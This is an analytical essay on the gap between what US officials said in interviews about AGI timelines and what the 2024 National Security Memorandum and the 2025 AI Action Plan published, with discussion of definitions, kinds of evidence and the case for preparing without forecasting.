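# What officials say about AGI and what their governments publish

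## What is compared: documents, interviews and confidential answers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at almost any cognitive task. Ben Buchanan, who had been the Biden White House's top adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, a New York Times Opinion podcast episode of March 2025, that AGI would probably arrive within a few years. Five months earlier, while Buchanan was still in office, President Biden had signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the government's main strategy on AI and national security. The memorandum gives no estimate of when AGI might arrive. The closest it comes to a forecast is a sentence that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose", shortly after a warning that nobody can predict technological change with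 certainty. The same contrast between what officials say and what governments publish appears elsewhere in Washington and in the European Union between 2022 and 2026, and people draw very different conclusions from it.

### AGI and neighbouring terms

No one has the authority to settle the definition of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a survey two decades earlier had collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The paper also argues that, without an agreed rule for settling the definition, each party can push the threshold that suits its scientific, commercial or regulatory purposes.

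Definitions of AGI differ in how much they require. Klein's is an AI system that can beat humans at almost any cognitive task. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, require somewhat less, namely systems that do most paid work, in many different fields, at least as well as people do. A definition can also be so loose that existing AI already meets it, in which case "AGI within three years" is no longer a forecast. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that some models on the market are already a kind of AGI, and has noted that the company's own model codes about as well as its top engineers.

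Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in all or nearly all domains, which is a higher standard than AGI. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, whatever abilities produce it. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often define it by a measurable change, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

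A system could count as AGI inside the company that built it years before it transforms anything. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it begins to show in productivity, labour markets or the balance of power. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after the adoption of electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so AI's effects may not lag as long. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

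A timeline is a person's estimate of when a given AI capability will arrive. To be useful, it needs a probability, such as "a 50 per cent chance by 2032". Without one, "AGI by 2032" might mean slightly better than even odds or near certainty, and listeners will assume whichever they expected to hear.

The choice of definition can move a forecast by 69 years. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues review, the median date for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, and for "full automation of labour" it was 2116. Part of this gap reflects a real difference, since automating all labour takes deployment as well as ability. But the review also reports that framing the same definition differently shifts estimates by ten to fifteen years. The review defines high-level machine intelligence inconsistently, in one place as machines that outperform humans at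 every task and in another as machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human. RAND discloses that language models drafted most of the review's prose and that people checked it. If specialists mix up definitions in print, an official answering a question on a podcast probably will too.

### Five kinds of evidence

**Published documents** are strategies, plans, memoranda, orders and rules that a government issues in its own name. Their wording and date are fixed, and they show what an administration was ready to commit to in public and what it ordered its agencies to do. The *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) sets many deadlines for things the government controls, from 30 days for setting up a working group on procurement to 540 days for guidance on biological and chemical research done on computers. In AGORA's unofficial copy of the full text, the closing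 list of definitions includes "frontier AI model" but not AGI.

A document cannot show what any one of its drafters thought, and part of it may be secret. The Biden administration's memorandum on AI, for example, has a classified annex. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that Maher Bitar, then on the National Security Council staff, announced in June 2024 that the text would be "speaking to many audiences at once" and that a portion would stay secret. The public text could read exactly as it does now even if the annex contained a forecast of AGI.

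**Statements in office** come with a name, a date and usually a question, which makes them easier to interpret than a paragraph that many people have edited. But the speaker is representing an employer. On 9 December 2024 Buchanan spoke at a public event, transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). The host, Gregory Allen, credited the memorandum with "wrestling openly with what might come of things like AGI". Buchanan replied by describing a shift towards general-purpose systems, "without getting into the AGI discussion". Less than three months later he discussed AGI with Klein. The December remark shows that he chose not to discuss AGI there, but it is not evidence about the date he would have given.

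In the same conversation, Allen observed that officials writing a regulation must by law state certain justifications, but need not list every reason they had in mind. He then asked whether Buchanan had been thinking about more general AI models in October 2022, when the administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Buchanan said he had long believed that AI and computing power mattered for national security, but declined to speak for his colleagues. He added that he would not look to "dense regulatory documents on export controls" to explain why things are as they are, and pointed instead to a speech by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser.

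**Statements made after leaving office** are often freer, but they rely more on memory. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* (2025), Buchanan recalled that many hypotheses he held on arriving at the White House in 2021, and "couldn't prove to anyone", had since come true. People tend to remember such hypotheses favorably and seldom mention the failed ones in interviews. Buchanan's recollection can be checked against his earlier writing, because he had argued in print for the importance of computing power before joining the government. But the hypotheses he named concerned national security and computing power, not when he expected AGI. If he recalled his 2021 view on that, it would need support from an earlier article on the subject.

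**Background conversations** are talks in which a journalist may report what an official thinks but may not name the official. In his introduction to the episode, for example, Klein attributes the view that AGI is coming in a couple of years to people in AI laboratories, researchers who follow their work and "former White House officials". Such evidence can show that a view is circulating before anyone will publicly admit to holding it. But a reader cannot tell how many officials there were, which offices they had held, or whether they would accept Klein's definition. The unnamed officials may also include Buchanan, the episode's named guest, since Klein mentions that Buchanan was one of the people who had contacted him. A reader who treats them as additional witnesses may therefore count him twice.

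**Confidential answers** are survey responses that researchers publish only in aggregate or without a name. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, collected such answers from 111 practitioners, most of them current or former US officials. Confidentiality makes it less risky to give an awkward answer, but it also prevents outside readers from connecting an answer to the person who gave it. They cannot find out, for example, whether a respondent who expects AGI in 2030 ever worked on a strategy that leaves AGI out.

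Readers can only compare statements made to different audiences under different rules, because none of the five is a private belief and private beliefs are almost never observable. Even a confidential answer is something a person chose to tell a survey team. The closest evidence of a private belief would be a dated note that an official wrote for nobody else and that later became public, but such notes are rare. Conduct is ambiguous too, since an official who backs chip controls may expect AGI in three years or may simply want to keep the chips out of China's weapons programmes. Some officials will have no settled estimate until an interviewer asks for one.

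### When a difference is a gap

The word "gap" suggests that an official or an office held one view and published another. Two statements support that charge only if they meet four conditions:

1. **The same person or office made both.** A president signs a memorandum on behalf of a whole government. A former adviser on a podcast speaks for one person.
2. **Both date from about the same time.** Expectations about AI move quickly. Between two surveys a year apart, the researchers' median for high-level machine intelligence went from 2060 to 2047.
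3. **Both concern the same capability.** This includes the stage: a laboratory's first AGI and an economy that AGI has changed are different events.
4. **Both carry the same degree of confidence.** Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2028 at 70 per cent can sign a sentence saying that certainty is impossible, and mean it.

A hypothetical example shows how demanding this comparison is. In October, a government publishes a strategy saying that AI capabilities "may advance rapidly". In March, the official who led the drafting, who has since left government, predicts "AGI within three years" in an interview.

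The condition about the person is only partly met. The speaker ran the office that produced the text, but the text also had to be acceptable to other people, and the speaker no longer speaks for any of them. The condition about time fails because five months is long in this field. Sarma and colleagues recount that four leading laboratories released major new models within 25 days in late 2025, which gives a forecaster plenty of reason to change an estimate. The condition about capability also fails, because "capabilities" could refer to anything from writing code to recognising faces, while the interviewee used a specific term without defining it. The condition about confidence fails too. "May" fits a 5 per cent chance and a 95 per cent chance equally well, and "within three years" has no probability attached, although in speech it often means "more likely than not".

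The pair therefore fits an official who held the March view all along and kept it out of the strategy just as well as one who changed their mind over Christmas. A follow-up question about what the official thought in October would help, though the answer would be a recollection and could be as unreliable as any other.

Suppose instead that in October the official had also written to a colleague giving a 70 per cent chance, by 2028, of systems able to do nearly any job done at a computer, and that the strategy had contained the official's own assessment, using the same definition, that the chance was 10 per cent. That would be a clear gap. Real cases are seldom so clear, mostly because the documents don't mention AGI, and omitting a subject doesn't contradict what an official says about it. To show that such a document conceals a forecast, one needs evidence that its drafters had a forecast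 and decided to leave it out.

### Date, vocabulary and urgency

Statements that fall short of a gap can still differ, and they can do so in three separate ways.

A difference in date is the simplest. One statement has a year or a range and the other has a later one, or none.

Readers can easily mistake a difference in vocabulary for a difference in date. The memorandum refers to "increasingly general-purpose" systems where Klein speaks of AGI, and the two phrases may describe much the same trend. Journalists also change the wording when they repeat a forecast. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* restates Buchanan's view from the Klein interview as a belief that "transformative AI" is likely before the end of the decade. Strictly, that is a forecast about AI's effects on society rather than its capabilities. The deadline is also later, since the people Klein cites expected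 AGI during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Someone who read only the two summaries might think they came from different forecasts.

Urgency is how soon and how forcefully a speaker or a text calls for action. A text can be urgent without forecasting when AGI will arrive. The Biden administration wrote that the government "must urgently consider" how the new kind of AI could transform the national security mission, and warned that it risked losing ground to competitors if it did not act with responsible speed, but the text contains no forecast year. An official can also mention AGI by 2030 in passing and propose nothing. Whether a date is given is therefore poor evidence of how concerned a government was about AI or whether an official's office was preparing for it.

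There are three competing explanations for the difference between what officials say and what their governments publish. The first is that the documents understate what officials believed at the time. The second is that governments are right to leave dates out of the documents, because they can prepare for AGI without committing to a year that nobody knows. The third is that the spoken forecasts are unreliable and the cautious documents are closer to what the evidence supports.

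## The view that officials expected more than their documents said

The best evidence that officials expected more from AI than their documents disclosed is Ezra Klein's podcast interview with Ben Buchanan, which New York Times Opinion released on 4 March 2025. Buchanan was on the Biden administration team behind the documents. Many former Biden officials had called Klein to tell him about their good work, but Buchanan seemed to him to want to warn people. He gave a rough date for AGI and said he had seen the grounds for it from inside the White House.

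### What Buchanan forecast

Buchanan expected "extraordinarily capable AI systems". He said he didn't love the term AGI but thought it would fit within the next couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency", though he gave no percentage for how likely.

Buchanan's forecast became more modest when Klein asked what such systems would be able to do. Buchanan gave what he called the canonical definition of AGI, which covers almost any cognitive task, and then said he did not know that we would "quite see that in the next four years or so". He expected something like AGI, with remarkable breadth and the ability in some cases to exceed human abilities more or less regardless of the field. When Klein suggested systems that could replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, Buchanan agreed, then added "or key parts" of those jobs.

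The episode's title, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, therefore overstates what the guest said. So does Klein's introduction, which describes AI that within two to three years can do basically anything a person can do behind a computer, and do it better than most people. The critic Gary Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, objected that Klein had declared AGI imminent "with too much certainty". That objection applies more to Klein than to Buchanan, whose forecast amounts to saying that something close to AGI will probably exist by January 2029.

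Buchanan also anticipated the suspicion that AGI is corporate hype. He said that in the White House, where he had no product to sell, he had seen "trend lines that looked very clear", and that the administration had tried to get the government and society ready. He did not name the trends or cite a benchmark, dataset or internal assessment, so nobody can check whether they pointed to 2028 or only to general improvement. He also said that AI companies seldom lobbied him for particular policies. Mostly, he recalled, they warned his team that the technology was coming much sooner than officials thought and that the government should get ready.

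Buchanan made his remark about laying foundations late in the conversation, when Klein pressed him on why White House staff who believed all this had no plans ready for mass job losses. Buchanan answered that they had talked to economists in 2023 and 2024, but that any robust response would need Congress, and Congress was not going to act. He said that nobody from the administration was claiming to have solved the problem, and that they had been building a foundation for something that would not arrive during their time in office and that the next team would have to deal with.

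Taken at face value, Buchanan's account supports nearly all of this view. By his account, he expected AGI to arrive after the administration left, perhaps within one presidential term, and helped prepare for it through documents that never name it. He did not invent the foundation story after leaving office, because at the December 2024 event that CSIS transcribed, he said that the administration had in many respects "laid a foundation" and that many of the vital decisions on AI and chips were still to come. But he didn't say then what the foundation was for, and he described the new systems as valuable to national security "even if they're not general intelligence".

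### What the memorandum contains on future capability

The October 2024 memorandum discusses future AI capability in only a few sentences, nearly all in the opening section. The most informative one says that the drivers of recent progress "show little sign of abating". The memorandum lists four drivers: compounding improvements in algorithms, more efficient hardware, industry's growing willingness to invest, and larger training datasets. The next sentence says that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". Later, the memorandum says that the frontier "is moving quickly" and that shared, multi-purpose systems may take over work that agencies now do with separate specialised tools.

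The drafters required the main agencies to report their progress every year for at least five years, until about 2030, so the plan covered the years in which Buchanan expected something like AGI. But the public text gives no date, range or probability for any AI capability.

The four drivers may well be the written counterpart of Buchanan's trend lines. If none of them is weakening, that is much of the argument for expecting far more capable systems soon. In his interview, Buchanan goes further and infers that the still-rising lines will probably reach something like AGI by early 2029. That is a large step, because a line can keep rising for a long time without reaching any particular threshold.

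The instructions on testing are better evidence of what the drafters were thinking than their sentences about the future. The administration told its AI Safety Institute, a body within the Commerce Department that tested models with companies' consent, to seek access to at least two frontier models before their release. The institute was to examine whether these models could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously or "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". AI that builds more AI is central to the scenarios in which superintelligence arrives soon. Officials probably would not have ordered a test for it if they had thought it fanciful, but governments routinely test for dangers they consider unlikely. The drafters also applied the order to "current and near-future" systems without defining "near-future".

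The classified annex might still contain a forecast. Two unnamed officials described the annex to reporters the day before the release, in a call that the White House later published as *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI* (2024). One said it "primarily addresses adversary threats", so it probably doesn't contain a general forecast of AGI, though it could contain an estimate of China's progress. The officials said frontier AI was "poised to shape" geopolitical, military and intelligence competition. Neither mentioned AGI, and no reporter asked about it. The reporters asked about autonomous weapons, companies' voluntary commitments, errors by commercial chatbots and export controls.

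### The interview and the memorandum compared

| Condition for a gap | Memorandum, October 2024 | Buchanan, March 2025 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person or office | President Biden, on behalf of the government | A former adviser, speaking for himself | Partly |
| About the same time | Before the election | After several major model releases | No |
| Same capability | "More powerful and general-purpose" AI | Something close to AGI | No |
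| Same confidence | "May" | "Quite likely" | No |

On this evidence the pair is not a proven gap, since "may" is compatible with "quite likely".

Still, "may" is a weak word for something you expect. If Buchanan already held his March view in October, the memorandum understated it. But the memorandum had to express more than Buchanan's view. It passed through clearance, in which agencies and White House offices comment on a draft and approve it, and an adviser's forecast could be lost there without anyone deciding to hide it. The sentence might also have matched what other senior people thought. The best check on this is what Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said, because he spoke about the future of AI on the day of the release and kept doing so after he left office.

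### Sullivan before and after leaving office

On 24 October 2024 Sullivan presented the memorandum to military and intelligence professionals in Washington. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) said he had been asking scientists, entrepreneurs and the heads of AI companies for four years what to expect next. At one end, some experts believed that capabilities would keep growing exponentially and building on themselves, and that this could happen "well within this decade". At the other, experts thought that AI had reached a plateau or soon would, so applying existing capabilities would matter most for the foreseeable future.

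Sullivan sided with neither group. He called the uncertainty unprecedented and said the government had to be ready for the entire range of possibilities "in 2025, 2027, 2030, and beyond".

Sullivan's speech was more specific about timing than the memorandum. Both came from the same office on the same day, so comparing them avoids two of the problems with Buchanan's interview. The comparison shows that senior officials had the fast scenario in mind when the memorandum came out. But Sullivan was describing other people's forecasts. He also spoke in public, and the White House posted the speech on its website, which is hard to reconcile with an effort to keep the possibility quiet.

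Sullivan sounded more alarmed three months later. With three days left in the job, he called the reporters of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column to warn that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed. He listed lethal weapons in many more hands, massive disruption of jobs and an avalanche of misinformation as possible results of failure, but said he was "not an AI doomer". The "few years" were a deadline for getting policy right, and he did not predict when AGI would arrive.

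In the same column, the reporters wrote that Biden's senior officials were "unusually blunt in private" about China, whatever they said in public. In background conversations, according to Axios, the officials presented every move as calculated to keep China from getting ahead in AI, with ethics, misinformation and job losses as lesser concerns. The column mentions no private forecast of AGI.

Officials in this administration did emphasize different things in private and in public, which makes other differences a little more believable. But this is weak support for a hidden timeline, because officials could want to stay ahead of China whether or not they expected AGI soon. The rivalry was also public, since Sullivan had named China repeatedly in October, though the memorandum used the term "strategic competitors".

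By August 2025 Sullivan was a professor at Harvard and could speak freely. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, asked him in the episode *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* how "AGI pilled" he was, slang for being convinced that AGI is near. Sullivan called transformative AI within the next couple of years "a distinct possibility" that governments had to base their plans on, and said he had taken it very seriously in office. He did not think it certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very smart people disagreed about how much still had to happen first.

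This is almost exactly his position of October 2024. He used the terms "AGI" and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) more readily, but he had not moved to an earlier date or given a probability. Since he was the most senior official, this counts against the view that officials reveal much bolder forecasts once they are free to speak.

Labenz also asked about *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems improve AI so fast that superintelligence soon follows. Sullivan had shared it "extremely broadly" and called people to ask how right it was. Some technologists told him it was totally credible, while others thought it less so. He took it seriously but found such questions "too imponderable at the moment", and preferred to work on cyber risks and help for people who lose their jobs. The scenario appeared in April 2025, so his reaction to it is not evidence of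 what he expected while the memorandum was being written.

Five months after the podcast, Sullivan turned this uncertainty into a method. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the magazine Foreign Affairs, set out eight possible worlds. (Tal Feldman, his co-author, had also worked on AI during the Biden administration.) The eight worlds come from combining the answers to three questions:

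- Does AI progress lead to superintelligence soon, or does it slow down and bring gradual gains?
- Are breakthroughs hard for a rival to copy, or easy?
- Is China racing for the frontier, or is it concentrating its efforts elsewhere?

The three questions have two possible answers each, which gives eight combinations. Superintelligence arrives soon in four of them, but this doesn't imply a 50 per cent chance, because Sullivan and Feldman did not treat the combinations as equally likely. They were trying to avoid a forecast. They wrote that Washington "does not need another prediction about the AI age" and should instead choose policies that hold up across several futures.

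A television interview the following month shows how easily someone could still turn this into a forecast. On CNN's *Amanpour* (2026), Walter Isaacson introduced the world in which AI reaches AGI and rivals struggle to catch up as "maybe the most likely, but also the most worrisome one". Sullivan replied that it was the first world the article laid out, and that many people, including the heads of major American AI companies, would say we were living in it. He didn't say he agreed with them or with Isaacson's ranking. He later called another possibility, in which competitors quickly follow any breakthrough, "totally credible".

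Sullivan's record therefore supports only a weaker version of the view. The memorandum understates what senior officials considered possible, since on the day it came out Sullivan described a dramatic change within the decade. The evidence that it also understates what they expected comes mainly from Buchanan. Both men worked on the memorandum, but afterwards Buchanan called something like AGI "quite likely" by early 2029, while Sullivan called it only "a distinct possibility" in the next couple of years. If they differed in the same way in October 2024, the White House had no single forecast that the memorandum could have left out.

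### Believers, incentives and changed minds

Critics of this view can argue that officials who expect AGI soon are more likely to be heard. They have more reason to seek interviews than colleagues who expect a plateau, and they make more interesting podcast guests. The newsletter Understanding AI, for example, described Buchanan as trying to convince journalists, policymakers and anyone who would listen to take transformative AI more seriously. His testimony shows that at least one well-placed adviser came to expect AGI soon, but not how common that expectation was among the people who wrote or approved the memorandum.

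Some evidence suggests that this was a minority view. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI*, a later interview, credits a "small team" in the White House with acting early on chips, before the rest of the world grasped what was coming. Buchanan had given a similar account in December 2024, when he named Tarun Chhabra and Chris McGuire among a group of colleagues thinking about computing power and competition with China. If only a few people expected so much, a document that everyone else also had to accept would naturally say less than those few believed. That would explain why the memorandum was cautious, even if no one in the White House concealed anything.

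Leaving office also changes what an official gains by making a forecast. Klein pointed out that Buchanan was not being paid by an AI company, which removes one obvious motive, but former officials have reputations to build and records to defend. Sullivan told Axios that he wanted to work on AI in the private sector, and he has taught a course at Harvard on the geopolitics of AI. Mark Beall, who directed AI strategy and policy at the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, joined the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that urges the government to prepare for AGI. Warning about AGI is part of that job. None of this makes a warning false, and Beall may well have taken the job because he was already worried.

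The motive to defend a record is most relevant to Buchanan's remark about foundations. Klein had asked, in effect, why an administration that saw something so large coming had done so little about it. If the technology was always due after January 2025, a modest record looks like sensible groundwork. Buchanan's answer may have been true, but it was also the most flattering one he could give. While in office, he had a reason not to give a date, because listeners could have taken it as the president's. So neither his silence in December nor his forecast in March is neutral evidence of what he believed.

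Buchanan's beliefs may also have changed. Klein said in the interview that the people contacting him had long expected transformative AI, but that they used to think it was five to fifteen years away and now thought it was two or three, because of the products they were releasing and what they were seeing at work. If Buchanan's expectations changed in the same way, a memorandum finished in October 2024 could have reflected his views at the time. On jobs, he told Klein that the trend line was "even clearer now" than it had been in 2023 and 2024.

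In the meantime, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released two strong models, V3 in December and R1 in January. OpenAI had released Deep Research, which in a few minutes produced a report that Klein judged at least as good as the median report his research teams could produce in days. Buchanan gave DeepSeek little weight, calling R1 "not that unusual" and saying the White House had been watching the company since November 2023. He did not say whether any other release had changed his mind, and Klein did not ask him when he first came to expect AGI within Trump's term.

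Officials who left government also gained easier access to AI tools. Sullivan told Labenz that "avid would be an understatement" for his use of them since leaving, and that he had used them much less as national security adviser. Klein asked Buchanan whether White House staff had at least had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, draft some options on job losses. Buchanan said they had not, because they first had to overcome the obstacles to government use of AI. Some of the officials who had been responsible for American AI policy may have become more impressed by AI after January 2025 because they could finally use it every day.

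## The view that documents are right to leave AGI dates out

If officials can change their minds about AGI within months, a government has a good reason to keep their forecasts out of its strategies. Agencies work from a strategy for years, and a date printed in it could be obsolete by the next model release. On this view, leaving out a date doesn't mean that anyone is hiding something. An official can be right both to hold a firm opinion about when AGI will arrive and to help write a document that gives no date.

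The best case for leaving AGI dates out comes from the Trump administration's main AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), and from Dean Ball, its main staff writer. Ball worked at the White House for five months. By September 2025, two months after the plan came out, he had left and was making forecasts that the plan does not include.

### Ball's forecast

On 24 September 2025 Ball recorded an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked how likely superintelligence was within 20 years, and Ball answered "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%". He added that narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are already superintelligent in a way. He thought AI was on course to reach general superintelligence in five to ten years, "maybe a little bit longer".

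He used "general superintelligence" to mean something "robustly better than humans in all cognitive domains". He said that AI had arguably reached that point in many areas compared with the average person, and that it was between one and ten years from beating the best people, depending on the area.

Ball's forecast is more useful than Buchanan's or Sullivan's because it has a definition, a deadline and a probability. However, Ball gave a probability only for the 20-year deadline, not for five to ten years.

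He also expected less dramatic change than many people who make similar forecasts. He doubted that intelligence alone could solve every problem, and thought that connecting AI to the physical world would take decades (some American nuclear submarines will not retire until the 2050s). He thought AI was already speeding up AI research, but that a shortage of computing power would limit the effect for at least five years. When Ball gave this forecast, he worked for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

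### Betting on a forecast and governing by it

Wiblin asked why someone with these expectations opposed most regulation of AI. Ball replied that he would bet on his picture of the future in financial markets, but that recommending policies "that affect many people" takes considerably more confidence. Being 60 or 70 per cent sure was not enough, because he expected the picture to change a lot. (Wiblin's written summary has Ball objecting to "imposing speculation on millions", a phrase that comes from the summary and not from Ball.)

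Ball's figures of 80 or 90 per cent and 60 or 70 per cent measure different things, so comparing them does not show that his own forecast passes this test. The higher figure is the chance that superintelligence arrives at all within 20 years. The lower one is his confidence in a whole "vision of the future", which also includes what form the systems take, who controls them and how society reacts. Every added claim makes the whole less likely. If superintelligence has an 85 per cent chance, and three further claims each have a 90 per cent chance when everything before them holds, the chance that all four are true is 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 62 per cent.

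Ball's example was continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills on the job as people do. Developers might achieve it by giving a model a very large working memory, which he thought would not change AI governance much. Or they might build a model that rewrites itself as it learns from everything it encounters, which would pose "a whole different set of risks". A law written for one approach would fit the other badly, and laws are hard to undo. He also expected AGI to change government itself, and saw little sense in extending ageing institutions to cover it.

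Ball made exceptions for threats that are already well defined. Experts know that a powerful enough quantum computer would break today's encryption, so the US government has set standards for replacements before one has been built. He said that biosecurity and cybersecurity belong in the same class, though their threats are less precisely defined, and that the Action Plan identified many such areas.

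Wiblin was not convinced. He said patients often ask a doctor what she would do in their place because they want the benefit of everything she knows, including what she could not defend in front of a committee. He added that in a couple of years Ball might have to admit he had almost proposed the right measure but held back. Ball answered that holding back was the better choice because he might be wrong, and that people generally trust their intuitions too much.

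In 2024 Ball opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, but in 2025 he supported its successor, SB 53. He changed his mind partly because of OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, which persuaded him that superhuman coding or mathematics was "well within sight". Waiting for such evidence before making rules works if there is enough time between seeing a capability and being harmed by it. Much of the disagreement between Ball and people who want earlier rules is about how long that interval will be.

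Ball was explaining why he opposed regulation, but it is reasonable to infer that the same reasoning kept AGI out of the plan, because a forecast in a national strategy soon becomes grounds for rules and budgets.

### What the Action Plan offers instead

Ball described the plan on the day of its release in *America's AI Action Plan*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He presented the plan as a catalogue of steps that agencies could take over the next one to three years with the money and legal powers they already had. He wrote that the question behind it was "What foundation should we lay in the short term" for success with advanced AI later. Buchanan had also used the foundation metaphor, for the Biden administration's work. Ball used it on publication day, so he was not defending a record after the fact. He did not define "advanced AI".

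In the plan's introduction, the White House promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", but gives no year for any of them. The plan comes closest to a timeline in the third of its three parts (as reproduced by AGORA), where the White House warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" through cyberattacks and through chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

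The recommended actions address that warning. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is to work with developers to test frontier systems for these risks. The Pentagon's research agency is to lead a programme on understanding and controlling AI. Institutions that receive federal research money must order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen sequences and customers. Other recommendations cover emergency response to AI failures, intelligence on foreign frontier projects, and data centres that can withstand attacks by the most capable states. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) welcomed many of these measures but noted that their value would depend on how agencies carried them out.

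The warning about cyberattacks soon proved correct. In April 2026, nine months after the plan, Vice President J.D. Vance held a call with the heads of the leading AI companies. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* traces the call to a White House briefing on Mythos, an Anthropic model that reportedly found flaws with ease in long-trusted software such as the Linux kernel. The warning did not need a date for AGI to be correct, but its "may" and "near future" would have been just as defensible if nothing had happened until 2028.

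### Is the missing word a virtue?

A week after the release, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, praised the omission in a commentary titled *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025). The commentary calls AGI an arbitrary term that lacks a clear definition and matters mainly to industry insiders. It also argues that AI laboratories gain users, data and revenue when they make AGI sound imminent, because anxious students and teachers rush to use their products. It recommends that policymakers focus on deploying and adopting AI on the basis of evidence.

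Ball had a related worry. In *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025), an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he wrote that people mean "radically different things" by artificial intelligence. Some expect systems that will soon do all human cognitive labour on their own, while others think this is impossible or refuse to consider it. Both groups are optimistic about AI and could support most of the plan's measures, but a paragraph on AGI would have forced the government to side with one of them.

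The CNAS argument about poor definitions justifies leaving out the term AGI, but not leaving out a forecast, because officials can describe what a system can do instead. The Biden memorandum did this without using the term when it ordered tests of whether models could build other models, though it gave no probability. A strategy could describe a capability in the same way and add "a 30 per cent chance by 2030". The administration has not consistently avoided loose terms either, since in September 2026 it made "Super Intelligence" the official name for all AI.

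A day after the CNAS commentary, Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) made the opposite complaint, faulting the plan for not addressing AGI, superintelligence or "alternate intelligence", its term for AI that approaches problems in ways no human would. Its example is AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 learned the board game Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. It came to dominate systems trained on human games, using moves that people had never played or had rarely considered.

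The piece warns that developers already understand their systems poorly and will understand more capable ones even less. It quotes the plan's admission of the first point and calls the proposed research "commendable as far as it goes, which is not nearly far enough". It argues that the government should pay for much more research, because companies earn less from studying these systems than from building them.

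*Viewpoint* gives no date for AGI and does not ask the government for one. It disagrees with the plan about the amount of research and its target. The target matters because an agency that read only the plan could spend its whole budget explaining why a current chatbot gave a particular answer, which is a different project from finding out how to control a system more capable than its makers.

### Preparing at 5 per cent, predicting at 50

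A calculation shows why a government can prepare for AGI without predicting it. Let *p* be the probability that AGI arrives during the period a plan covers. Suppose preparing costs 1 unit whether or not AGI arrives, and prevents a loss of 20 units if it does. A government that does not prepare then has an expected loss of 20*p*, so preparing is worthwhile when 20*p* is greater than 1, or *p* is above 5 per cent.

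Officials should write "AGI will probably arrive" only if *p* is above 50 per cent. If *p* is between 5 and 50 per cent, they should prepare but not write that sentence. At 30 per cent, for example, the expected loss from doing nothing is 6 units, compared with 1 unit for preparing, but the correct forecast would be that AGI probably won't arrive in the period. A document can therefore coherently recommend preparations without making a forecast.

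The threshold is the cost of a measure divided by the loss it prevents, so it differs between measures. If preparation prevents only half the loss, it is worthwhile when the probability is above 10 per cent. A strict law might have a cost of 14 units, from lost innovation and rules that stay in force after they stop being useful. If it prevented the full loss of 20, it would be worthwhile only above 70 per cent. This is one way to explain Ball's position, since he could support DNA screening and model testing on a modest probability and still find 60 or 70 per cent too low for ambitious regulation. He did not put numbers on either cost, and someone who thinks regulation does less harm, or that a catastrophe would be much worse than 20, would get a lower threshold.

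To use the formula, somebody still has to forecast whether *p* is above 5 per cent, and over what period. An 80 per cent chance spread evenly over 20 years is 4 percentage points a year, or 12 points over the three years that the plan's measures cover, which is well above the 5 per cent threshold. If nearly all of that chance lay in the second decade, a measure that takes a year to set up could wait. The forecast can be rough, and officials can leave it out of the document, but they need it to choose sensibly between acting now and acting later.

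### What the public cannot check

The main problem with leaving the forecast out is that this judgment goes unpublished. Some measures in the plan make sense however AI develops, but the value of others depends heavily on how close AGI is.

| Measure in the plan | If AI stays near its 2025 level | If AGI is a few years away |
|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Useful | More urgent |
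| Testing frontier models for weapons and cyber risks | Useful | More urgent |
| Data centres secured against the most capable states | Useful for secret data, but expensive | Possibly essential |
| Rapid retraining of displaced workers | Useful | May train people for jobs that AI soon takes over |

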